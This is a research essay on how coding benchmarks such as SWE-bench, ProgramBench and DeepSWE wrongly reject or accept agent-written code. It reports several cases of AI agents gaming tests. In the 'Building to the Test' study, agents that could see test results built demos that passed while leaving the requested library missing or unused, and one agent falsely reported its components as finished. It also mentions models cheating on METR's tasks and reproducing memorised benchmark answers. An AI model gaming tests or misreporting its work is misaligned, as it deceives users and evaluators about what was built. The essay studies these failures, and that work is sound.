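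Thompson argued that engineers divide circuits into modules to make them manageable for human designers. Modules may likewise be less useful to an agent that writes a program in one go and never returns to it. In a typical run, GPT 5.4 wrote nearly all of its final code in a single step, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, with its largest edit typically producing 44% of the final code and an average of 18.3 file modifications per run. Yet its programs had only about a quarter as many functions as the originals, so writing everything at once can't fully explain why the rebuilt programs have so few functions.

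Training is another possible cause. In the Snorkel AI interview, John Yang attributes the models' preference for Python to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. He says GPT models overwhelmingly choose Python, while Claude models vary more and sometimes use Go or Rust. Every model had the same tasks and the same simple agent software, so these differences must come from the models. To learn which stage of training produced them, researchers would need to compare versions of one model with different post-training.

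Habit seems the best explanation for what the agents chose, and the tests did not penalize it. John Yang considers a model that scores 80% with single Python files a meaningful achievement, "but we can ask more out of the models", such as code that is readable, well styled and portable. That would mean adding those qualities to the requirements and finding some way to score them, which would bring back some human views about how a program should look.

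### A forced change of language

The agents used the original program's language in exactly half of the 1,800 runs. They chose Python in 36% of runs, even though the benchmark's programs were written in compiled languages.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but required the agent to use a different language from the original program's, to stop models from reciting memorised source code. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the other four. The share of runs in Python rose to 51%.

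The experiment can't show whether the drop for the two Opus models occurred because they had been relying on memorised code or because they had good reasons for their first choice. One such reason is that a program in the same language may print numbers in exactly the same format with no extra work.

The improvement in the GPT models is more surprising, because a restriction can only remove possible solutions. The restriction must have kept the models from making choices that suited them badly. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may not reliably identify the best language for a task and for their own abilities. In these runs, the models may have been wrong to follow the human programmers' choice of language, and they did not correct this when they were free to choose.

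### The original program as the specification

An agent in ProgramBench can choose any software architecture but has very little freedom over behaviour, because the original program, including its mistakes, is the specification. If the original prints a misspelled error message and a test checks for that message, a new program that spells the word correctly fails the test, even though most users would prefer the correct spelling.

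The source code also influenced which behaviour the tests check, because the test-writing agent read it and added tests for lines that hadn't yet run. Programmers often write such lines for special cases, such as an empty file or two conflicting options, so the tests reflect the cases that the original programmers thought of. A new program with a different design may have its own special cases that the tests weren't written to reach, so it could pass every test and still fail on those inputs.

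Yang and colleagues argue that the tests are fair because an agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command on the original program. They audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented options or subcommands. In five tasks, they found that outputs could plausibly depend on implementation details, such as how decimals are rounded, but the tests didn't check those outputs.

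*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an online critique, disputes the first finding. It gives the example of seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences, whose subcommands hrum and kfreq appear in the tests but not in the documentation supplied to the agent. An agent could run these commands only if it guessed their names or remembered them from training. If the example is right, the audit missed at least one case. Unlike the over-strict tests in SWE-bench, an earlier coding benchmark, these tests check real behaviour that a user could observe, but the agent has no reasonable way to find it.

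The critique proposes giving important behaviour more weight than obscure features and testing whether other software that depends on the program still works with the new version. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they had Claude write a C compiler and used it to compile the Linux kernel. Such a test would count a difference from the original as an error only if it broke the dependent software, so harmless differences would pass. It would also miss faults in any feature that the chosen software doesn't use.

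### Writing the specification first

An agent in ProgramBench has to find out what the original program does before it can copy it. Chen and colleagues found that agents often start coding too early or forget what they have learned.

The main example is gomplate, a program that fills in text templates and has a large library of built-in functions. An agent using GPT-5.5 found the full list of function groups on its fourth turn. Six of the groups never appeared again in its reasoning or commands, and its final program left them out and so failed 126 tests. Another agent, using a smaller Qwen model, read the correct definition of a function called Seq but wrote it with the wrong input and output types. It rewrote that part five times and repeated the error each time, failing 25 of the 43 tests for that function.

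SpecFirst divides the work between two agents. The first tries unusual inputs, triggers errors and combines options, then writes a specification under six headings:

- Overview
- Flags (the options that a user can set)
- Input
- Output format
- Error patterns
- Edge cases

The second agent writes the program from this specification and the original executable and documentation. The specification has no headings for files, modules or functions, so it leaves the software architecture open.

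Chen and colleagues tested SpecFirst with four models on all 200 tasks. It improved test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% compared with a single agent, with statistically significant gains for every model. The second agent also started writing code earlier and produced larger programs. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the first agent can take up to 1,000 turns of its own.

Swartout and Balzer argued that people often can't finish a specification before they begin the implementation. In their example, a package router, the designers had no finished machine to try out. SpecFirst can start with the specification because the program already exists, so its behaviour is settled and an agent can observe it. Even so, nobody can tell when a SpecFirst specification is complete. The first agent decides when to stop, and the second may go back to the executable if it finds a gap in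 the specification.

### Planning with and without a skeleton

SpecFirst varies how well an agent knows the required behaviour, not how much of the design it receives. To test the effect of a prescribed architecture on its own, researchers could give one group of agents the original program's list of files and functions, let another group choose their own, and score both by running the finished programs. ProgramBench would suit this experiment because the original source code exists and the tests don't depend on it.

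Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, provide indirect evidence. They built teams in which a lead agent gives work to others, and varied whether these workers helped with planning, writing code or checking it. They measured the value of the extra help with this formula:

efficiency = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

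On ProgramBench, teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Help with planning added 3.8 points for every extra $100, while the alternatives added at most 2.4. A team whose workers only planned scored as well as one whose workers helped at every stage, at half the cost.

The result was different on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Commit0 tasks in which agents receive the file layout, the function headers and the tests. Help with writing code was the most valuable there. Samway and colleagues explain that the skeleton already supplies most of the plan.

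This fits the idea that a prescribed software architecture removes a difficult part of the task, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. On ProgramBench, much of the planning consisted of running the original program to discover its behaviour, which Commit0's agents don't have to do because they can read the tests. Models also score close to the maximum on Commit0-Lite, probably because they trained on the same public libraries, so any kind of help could raise their scores only slightly.

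The number of worker agents also affected the software architecture. On ProgramBench, adding workers split the code into more files, which the lead agent then had to fit together, and the gains levelled off beyond four workers. Yang and colleagues measured programs that were each written by a single agent, which may partly explain why those programs had so few files.

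## Coding tests that reject correct solutions

ProgramBench's tests only run the finished program, so they don't depend on how its code is written. SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark, asks an agent to fix or extend an existing program. Its tests call functions inside that program, and some pass only if the agent makes the same choices as the person who wrote the original fix.

### How SWE-bench turns a code change into a task

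SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A GitHub issue is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a project's maintainers review and may merge into the main version. The benchmark's designers collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They turned each one into a task:

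1. They restore the code to its state before the pull request.
2. They give the agent this code and the text of the issue.
3. They hold back the human's code change, which is the reference solution, and the tests that came with it.
4. They run two groups of tests on the agent's version. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and pass with the human's change, so they should show whether the agent has resolved the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the human's change, so they should show whether the agent has broken anything else.

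The agent succeeds only if its version passes every test in both groups.

The agent may edit any file and use any method, but the fail-to-pass tests come from the same pull request as the reference solution. Developers write such tests to check their own changes and have little reason to make them work with other solutions. *UTBoost* (2025), a study of SWE-bench's tests, lists overly specific tests among the benchmark's known problems.

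### Screening the original tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a `copy` option but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. An agent might reasonably make the option work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a two-sentence warning with the exact wording they settled on in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read.

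OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three of them rating each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear issue descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

The 61.1% figure probably overestimates the share of tests that were unfair. OpenAI used the most severe of three reviewers' ratings, so one reviewer could remove a task. If each reviewer independently and wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, three reviewers would remove 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

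The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase. Unfair tasks had probably made the models look less capable than they were.

### A function name missing from the issue

OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified again in 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

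One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make these diagrams show type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. The human who did this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the test file begins by importing it by name.

The issue never mentions get_annotation. If an agent puts the same code in a function with another name, or adds it to an existing function, the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file. The agent then fails even if its diagrams are correct. The sorting test that called partition() had the same fault.

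Other tests check features that the issue doesn't request. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the human's pull request resolved three issues. The agent receives the text of only one, but the tests cover all three.

The table shows what the engineers found. The number of tasks and the share of the whole benchmark follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Main flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
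|---|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests of unstated features | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% rate applies to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a capable model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. The audit found over-strict tests in 9.8% of all Verified tasks and flaws of any kind in 16.4%.

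The true shares could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. O3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution, but the tests may still reject other correct ones. For example, a test that requires the function name the human chose would not have stopped o3 if o3 always happened to choose the same name.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an earlier Epoch AI report, gave a lower estimate. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved as well raised the estimate to 10%.

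Brand and Denain used a strict standard because they wanted an upper limit, but OpenAI later found more flaws than that limit, perhaps partly because it had more reviewers per task. The threshold for calling a task invalid also matters. A reviewer who expects an agent to know a project's conventions would find fewer invalid tasks, as Brand and Denain note. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

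### Scores above the apparent limit

If the 82 tasks that OpenAI called flawed were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6% (418 of 500). If only the 49 with over-strict tests were impossible, the limit would be 90.2%. The best score in OpenAI's audit was below both limits, but *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a 2026 article on newer benchmarks, says that models eventually reached nearly 100% on SWE-bench and its variants. To score 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a model would have to pass 475 tasks, including at least 57 of the 82.

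Some of those tasks must therefore be possible. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. For example, get_annotation is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, so a model that follows common naming conventions is more likely to guess it than one that doesn't.

The other explanation is memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's later history that the framework had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1.

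OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the reference solution and the tests, so a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the exact pattern that the human had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from deleted code.

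These examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI doesn't give the share of the 500 tasks that each model remembered, so the results can't show how much remembering solutions raised the scores. A model that remembers a solution might also have been able to solve the task without it.

Memorization is hard to detect by comparing an agent's code with the human solution. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that removes comments and checks whether a submission contains the entire reference solution. The script would not flag a model that remembered only edit_only and passed the Django test with code that was otherwise its own. Exact matches can also occur by chance when the solution is short, and Brand and Denain found that the human solutions to the quickest tasks change an average of only five lines.

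Over-strict tests thus favour models that remember details of the human solution, such as get_annotation, and fail models that solve the problem correctly in their own way. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so that agents can't look up the answer, but as with ProgramBench, this doesn't help if a model memorised the answer in training.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

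In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks that also come from past code changes. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

An automatic filter checked the 731 public tasks, using the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

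OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main kinds:

- **Over-strict tests** reject correct solutions, as the pylint test did.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

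In one task, the agent must convert entries from a table of contents into text. The prompt specifies the exact spacing, and its examples begin with one space before a vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the prompt fails them.

SWE-bench Pro's prompts are more detailed than those in the original SWE-bench. This should make strict tests fairer, because the prompt can supply details the tests require, such as function names. But more detail also creates more chances for the prompt and the tests to disagree, and it leaves the agent fewer design choices, much as Commit0's skeletons do.

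Pro's percentages cover the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%. Both audits could have missed flaws, since reviewers did not examine 445 of Pro's tasks or 362 of Verified's. The filter for Pro selected tasks that showed signs of a flaw, whereas OpenAI selected tasks in Verified by how often o3 failed them. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks.

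The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks, in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Low-coverage tests, which are easier to satisfy, explain some of these passes. In the AI-assisted review, about 30 tasks had such tests, so at least 26 of the passes were on tasks with other flaws. Using the engineers' figures, that number is at least 36.

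Memorisation is a less likely explanation here than for Verified. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. The models may have guessed some of the hidden requirements correctly, or the reviewers may have called some tasks broken even though a capable agent could work out the requirements from the surrounding code.

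### Evidence that false rejections are rare

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assumed in a 2026 study that Verified had no false rejections. It made this assumption because OpenAI's reviewers had already removed many unfair tests and project maintainers had found few false rejections in a small check. The maintainers read 31 agent-written solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. A maintainer would have merged a failed solution for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

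Even for a random sample, one case in 27 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19%. METR says it did not select these solutions at random, and they came from a pilot and a later check, so they are only weak evidence about Verified as a whole.

METR and OpenAI also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers considered whether a test would reject any correct solution, including one that no agent had written, while METR's maintainers judged only the code that agents had submitted. Rejecting an agent's incorrect code is not a false rejection, even if the same test would also reject correct code. The maintainers also applied their usual standards for merging code, so rejecting a solution that worked but was badly written would not have counted as a false rejection either.

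METR's assumption may have been reasonable for its own purpose, since METR found little change when it re-estimated its results with a false-rejection rate of 3.7%. But finding out whether tests exclude unfamiliar designs requires checking correct solutions that agents rarely produce, and a sample of typical failures contains few of those.

### When a strict test is fair

Other code often depends on a function's name. If 50 files call a function and an agent renames it in only one place, the program breaks, however sensible the new name is. Similarly, Epoch AI tells agents not to change the project's tests because an agent might otherwise reorganise the code sensibly but change a method's name or the form of its output, and the original tests would then fail.

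A test that enforces an existing name checks that the new code still works with the old code. The agent can find the name by searching the project, even if the issue doesn't state it. Requiring that name is a human design decision that restricts the solution, but the program's users have good reason to want it.

The function get_annotation did not exist until the human wrote the fix, so only the fix itself and the test file depended on it. An agent had no way to discover the name and no practical reason to choose it.

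The edit_only parameter is harder to classify. Django's users type parameter names into their own programs, so maintainers have reason to choose the names carefully and keep them stable. The name is therefore part of what the maintainers wanted, and a test can fairly require it if the task states it. The issue text in the SWE-bench version omits the name, so the text is as much at fault as the test.

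The auditors of Pro had to draw this distinction many times. OpenAI gave its AI investigators access to each project because nearby code often supplies details missing from an incomplete prompt. Reasonable reviewers can still disagree about how much an agent should infer. The categories chosen in the two reviews of Pro overlapped in only 74% of the cases that the AI-assisted review had flagged.

### A proposal to stop relying on one solution

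*Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding benchmarks should stop deriving their tests from one reference solution. All six authors work at Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and two of their three examples of better grading come from Tessl's own blog.

Gorinova and colleagues say that SWE-bench relies on the human's pull request in two ways. The tests come from it, and the designers selected issues that had already led to a clean, merged change. Real requests are often vaguer, and developers may want an agent to design a new interface or reorganise a program. Gorinova and colleagues consider a single reference solution a fair standard only when a task is so tightly specified that the agent has no real choice.

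The paper sometimes overstates the problem, as when it says that benchmarks grade a solution by its closeness to a reference. SWE-bench doesn't compare the agent's code with the human's. In one task that OpenAI's reviewers approved, sympy's kernS function crashes on a particular formula. The test calls kernS with that formula and checks the result, so any fix that works will pass. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small bug fixes, which leave little room for an original design even when the tests are fair.

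To replace tests that depend on one solution, Gorinova and colleagues suggest three kinds of test:

- **Property tests** check a condition that every correct answer must satisfy.
- **Reference oracles** supply the correct answers from a trusted source, such as a slow but simple program.
- **Differential tests** run two or more implementations on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

A small problem shows how these checks can disagree. Suppose a function must return any whole number from 0 to 6 whose square leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The two correct answers are 2 and 5, because 2² = 4 and 5² = 25 = 3 × 7 + 4. The property test below squares the returned number and checks the remainder. The oracle tries all seven numbers and accepts either correct one. The differential test compares the function with a reference solution that returns 2.

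| Output | Correct? | Property test | Oracle | Differential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | passes | passes | passes |
| 5 | yes | passes | passes | fails |
| 3 | no | fails | fails | fails |
| No number | no | passes | fails | fails |

The property test accepts a function that returns nothing, just as GenProg's tests accepted an empty list. The test writer can fix this by adding a second property, that the function must return a number. But the writer has to think of that property, and the method doesn't show when the list of properties is complete.

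The oracle gives the right result in every row, but few software tasks have one. Trying every possible answer works for seven numbers but would take far too long for very large ones. New features are even harder to check, because no earlier program does what the issue describes. ProgramBench can use the original program as an oracle only because its tasks are to copy that program.

The differential test rejects 5, a correct answer, just as an exact-match test can reject a valid order for two people of the same age. Comparing outputs with one reference solution can therefore make grading stricter than SWE-bench's own tests. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others in which 29.6% of the agent solutions that SWE-bench had accepted behaved differently from the human solution. Gorinova and colleagues present this as a weakness of the benchmark, but by their own argument a difference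 from the reference isn't necessarily an error. Brand and Denain warn that adding tests only the reference solution can pass could make a task impossible.

Gorinova and colleagues propose comparing an agent's solution with alternative implementations, which helps if those implementations are correct and varied. If one returns 2 and another returns 5, the test writer learns that the choice doesn't matter. The benefit disappears if all the alternatives return 2 because the programmers learned the same habits. Language models could easily write the alternatives, but models trained on similar human code may well make the same choices.

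For benchmarks that keep a single reference solution, the paper recommends stating which of the solution's behaviours the task requires and which are incidental. This is probably the easiest improvement to make. If the designers of the pylint task had marked get_annotation as incidental, they would have noticed that the tests shouldn't import it.

The designers could then have tested pyreverse by running it and reading its diagram. The test would no longer depend on a function name, but they would still have to decide what text the diagram should contain. The user's code contains the type "str", and the output requested in the issue is "something like" the word "String". A test that accepted only one of these words could reject a reasonable solution, so the designers would have to accept both or make the request more precise.

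*Position* argues for these remedies but doesn't test them, so it gives no evidence of how many false rejections they would prevent. It also calls for graders to assess whether code follows a project's conventions and reuses existing code. Such rules don't require one particular solution, but they are explicit human preferences about how a program should be built. The paper says the underlying difficulty is stating what a system should do, in terms a computer can grade, without also stating how to do it.

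### Tests written for the benchmark

DeepSWE, released in May 2026 by the company Datacurve, applies some of these ideas. Epoch AI says it has 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. The task writers never added their solutions to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model learned them in training. They also wrote a grading program by hand for each task, to check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* entry, the agent never sees these graders.

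*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes a task in which an agent must extend ABS, a small programming language. ABS programmers can already select part of a list by giving a start and an end, and the agent has to let them add a step, so that a step of 2, for example, returns every second item. A grader can check this by running short ABS programs, regardless of which functions the agent adds to the language.

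The prompt specifies the new notation exactly, so a test may fairly require it. Tests of zero or negative steps would need more care. In Python, a negative step reads a list backwards, but in another language it might be an error. A grader that required Python's behaviour would be too strict if the prompt didn't specify it.

The article also reports DeepSWE scores of 70% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for Claude Opus 4.8. If GPT-5.5 could not have remembered the solutions, at most 30% of the tasks can be impossible. That limit is too high to show that DeepSWE's tests are fairer than Pro's. Even the tests that GPT-5.5 passed could reject other correct solutions.

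In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions through their own graders. After Kim fixed a setup problem that had made every solution fail, four (3.5%) still failed, and they failed again when run separately. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software since Datacurve built the environment.

This check costs less than a dollar and finds tasks whose reference solution and test contradict each other. It can't find over-strict tests, because a test that copies the details of a reference solution will always accept that solution. According to METR, every human solution in SWE-bench Verified passes, including the one that contains get_annotation.

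To find an over-strict test, an auditor needs a correct solution that differs from the reference solution. Faros AI, a company that evaluates coding agents on businesses' past engineering work, collected several solutions from different models for each of about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A language model graded the solutions against a checklist without knowing which model had written each one. Faros AI wanted to find its grader's mistakes, so it examined solutions that failed the tests but that the grader rated highly. Those solutions are also a good place to look for correct ones that the tests rejected.

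## Code that passes the tests and is still rejected

Over-strict tests reject correct code, but tests can also accept code that the people who asked for it would refuse to use. These false acceptances are the best reason to keep some human design in a specification, because some of what people need from a program doesn't show in its output. It is hard to tell which design rules serve such a need and which only describe how people usually write code.

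### Human review of code that passed

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares test results with full human review, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without access to the tests, which came from the maintainers' own solutions. Its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points.

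METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, at most one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge, although four had passed all the tests. The table shows how often each fault appeared.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
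| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so a pass gave almost no information about them. Four attempts are too few for exact comparisons, since each one accounts for 25 percentage points. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the average time the original maintainers had spent on a task. The reviewers, who had not written the original solutions, call these estimates very rough.

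METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, and METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. It asked them to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing attempts in the earlier study, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

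The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. METR adjusted this figure for disagreement among reviewers. It also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the automatic grader's scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

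The 68% is uncertain too. Accepting 32 of 47 changes gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 80%, so the model in the example could score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure of good code, because they rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of these rejections were over small matters.

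The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

### Wrong behaviour, broken code and style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it and added a bug. Others broke neighbouring code. The rest worked, but the maintainers objected to how the agent had written them, for example because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

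A user could observe wrong behaviour or broken neighbouring code, and better behavioural tests would catch both without restricting how anyone writes the code. These failures are therefore a reason to write more tests rather than to specify more of the design. But no test of the program's output would have prevented the rejections for style.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed and didn't do the job. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes failed only on style, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

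METR's style category combines two complaints that may deserve different treatment. Long, repetitive code takes more time to read. Code that departs from a project's conventions might also slow readers down, or it might only look unusual. The maintainers' decisions can't distinguish these cases, because reviewers can reject a change they dislike without predicting what would go wrong if the project merged it.

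### A demo in place of a library

Some rules about a program's form have an obvious practical purpose. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents a working data table built with React, a framework for web pages, and asked them to rebuild it in Angular, another framework. The agents had to produce a reusable library, meaning code that other applications can call, and were told that its parts should not be "monolithic demos".

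The researchers' 222 tests operated the table in a browser, for example by sorting rows or resizing columns. A library has nothing to display until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was meant to call the library. A correct library with a suitable demo would pass all 222 tests.

The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did three runs without access to the tests and six in which it could use them while it worked. In those six, it could see which tests had failed but couldn't read the tests themselves. In three of those runs, the instructions also described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

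Ma and colleagues then checked whether the library actually ran four parts of the table (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation). The totals below are calculated from their run-by-run results.

| Agent | Could use the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts missing from the library or unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 3 | 165–189 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 6 | 222 | 4 of 24 |
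| GPT-5.5 | no | 3 | 148–173 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 6 | 161–222 | 16 of 24 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never used them, and it delivered a real library. The other five GPT-5.5 runs with access scored 221 or 222, and in each the demo did at least three of the four jobs by itself.

In 12 of the 20 faulty cases, the library contained code for the job but the demo never called it. In the other eight, the library had no working code for the job. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run with the same original score. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only an application with its main code in a single 1,758-line file, but the agent's closing message described the requested components as finished.

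A single file was an acceptable answer in ProgramBench, where the task specified only behaviour. Here the user had asked for something that other applications could use, and the tests didn't check for that. The agents met what the tests measured, much as Thompson's evolved circuit worked on the one chip and at the temperatures used to test it. For someone who needs a library, an incomplete one that passes 189 tests is more useful than a demo that passes 222, so ranking these results by score put them in the wrong order.

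The missing requirement concerns software architecture, but it can become a behavioural test if somebody builds a second application on the library and tests that application. Ma and colleagues did this for the six runs in which the agents had no access to the tests, since none of those agents had built a demo. They had to write separate connecting code for each library because each agent had organised its library differently. Specifying the library's interface in advance would save this work, but it would also determine part of the design.

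Access to the tests also affected work that the tests didn't measure. Each Claude run without access included 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests and the file needed to publish the library, but none of the six Claude runs with access included either. The study covers one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the pattern is among other agents and kinds of software. The study does show that an agent can score nearly perfectly on sound behavioural tests without building what the user requested.

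### Which solutions count

Evaluators also have to decide how to count an attempt that passes in a way that breaks the rules. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half of the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR called none of these estimates robust.

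The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, and the tests don't determine which one an evaluator should report. An evaluator who counts attempts that pass by cheating as successes measures how often a model passes, even in ways no user would want. Counting them as failures measures how often the model does acceptable work under those conditions, but may hide an ability to solve the same tasks honestly. An evaluator who leaves them out assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, which is doubtful if models cheat more often on hard tasks.

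A stricter standard of acceptance can have a similar effect even without cheating. In the March study, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on SWE-bench tasks at about 50 minutes using the automatic grader and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

### Programs that have to change

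Maintainers often defend style rules by saying that untidy code will be harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196.

One problem starts with a program that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. At the second checkpoint, it must also search JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches based on the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth checkpoints, while an agent that kept the language-specific parts separate can add to those parts instead.

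The specification covers only commands, inputs and outputs, and the agent chooses the software architecture itself. It never receives the tests. At each checkpoint, the agent gets its earlier code and the new requirements but not the earlier conversation, so it has to infer its previous decisions from the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measure what they call structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity collects in a few complicated functions. They start with cyclomatic complexity, CC, which is the number of independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. They combine this with the number of lines of code, SLOC:

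mass = CC × √SLOC

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

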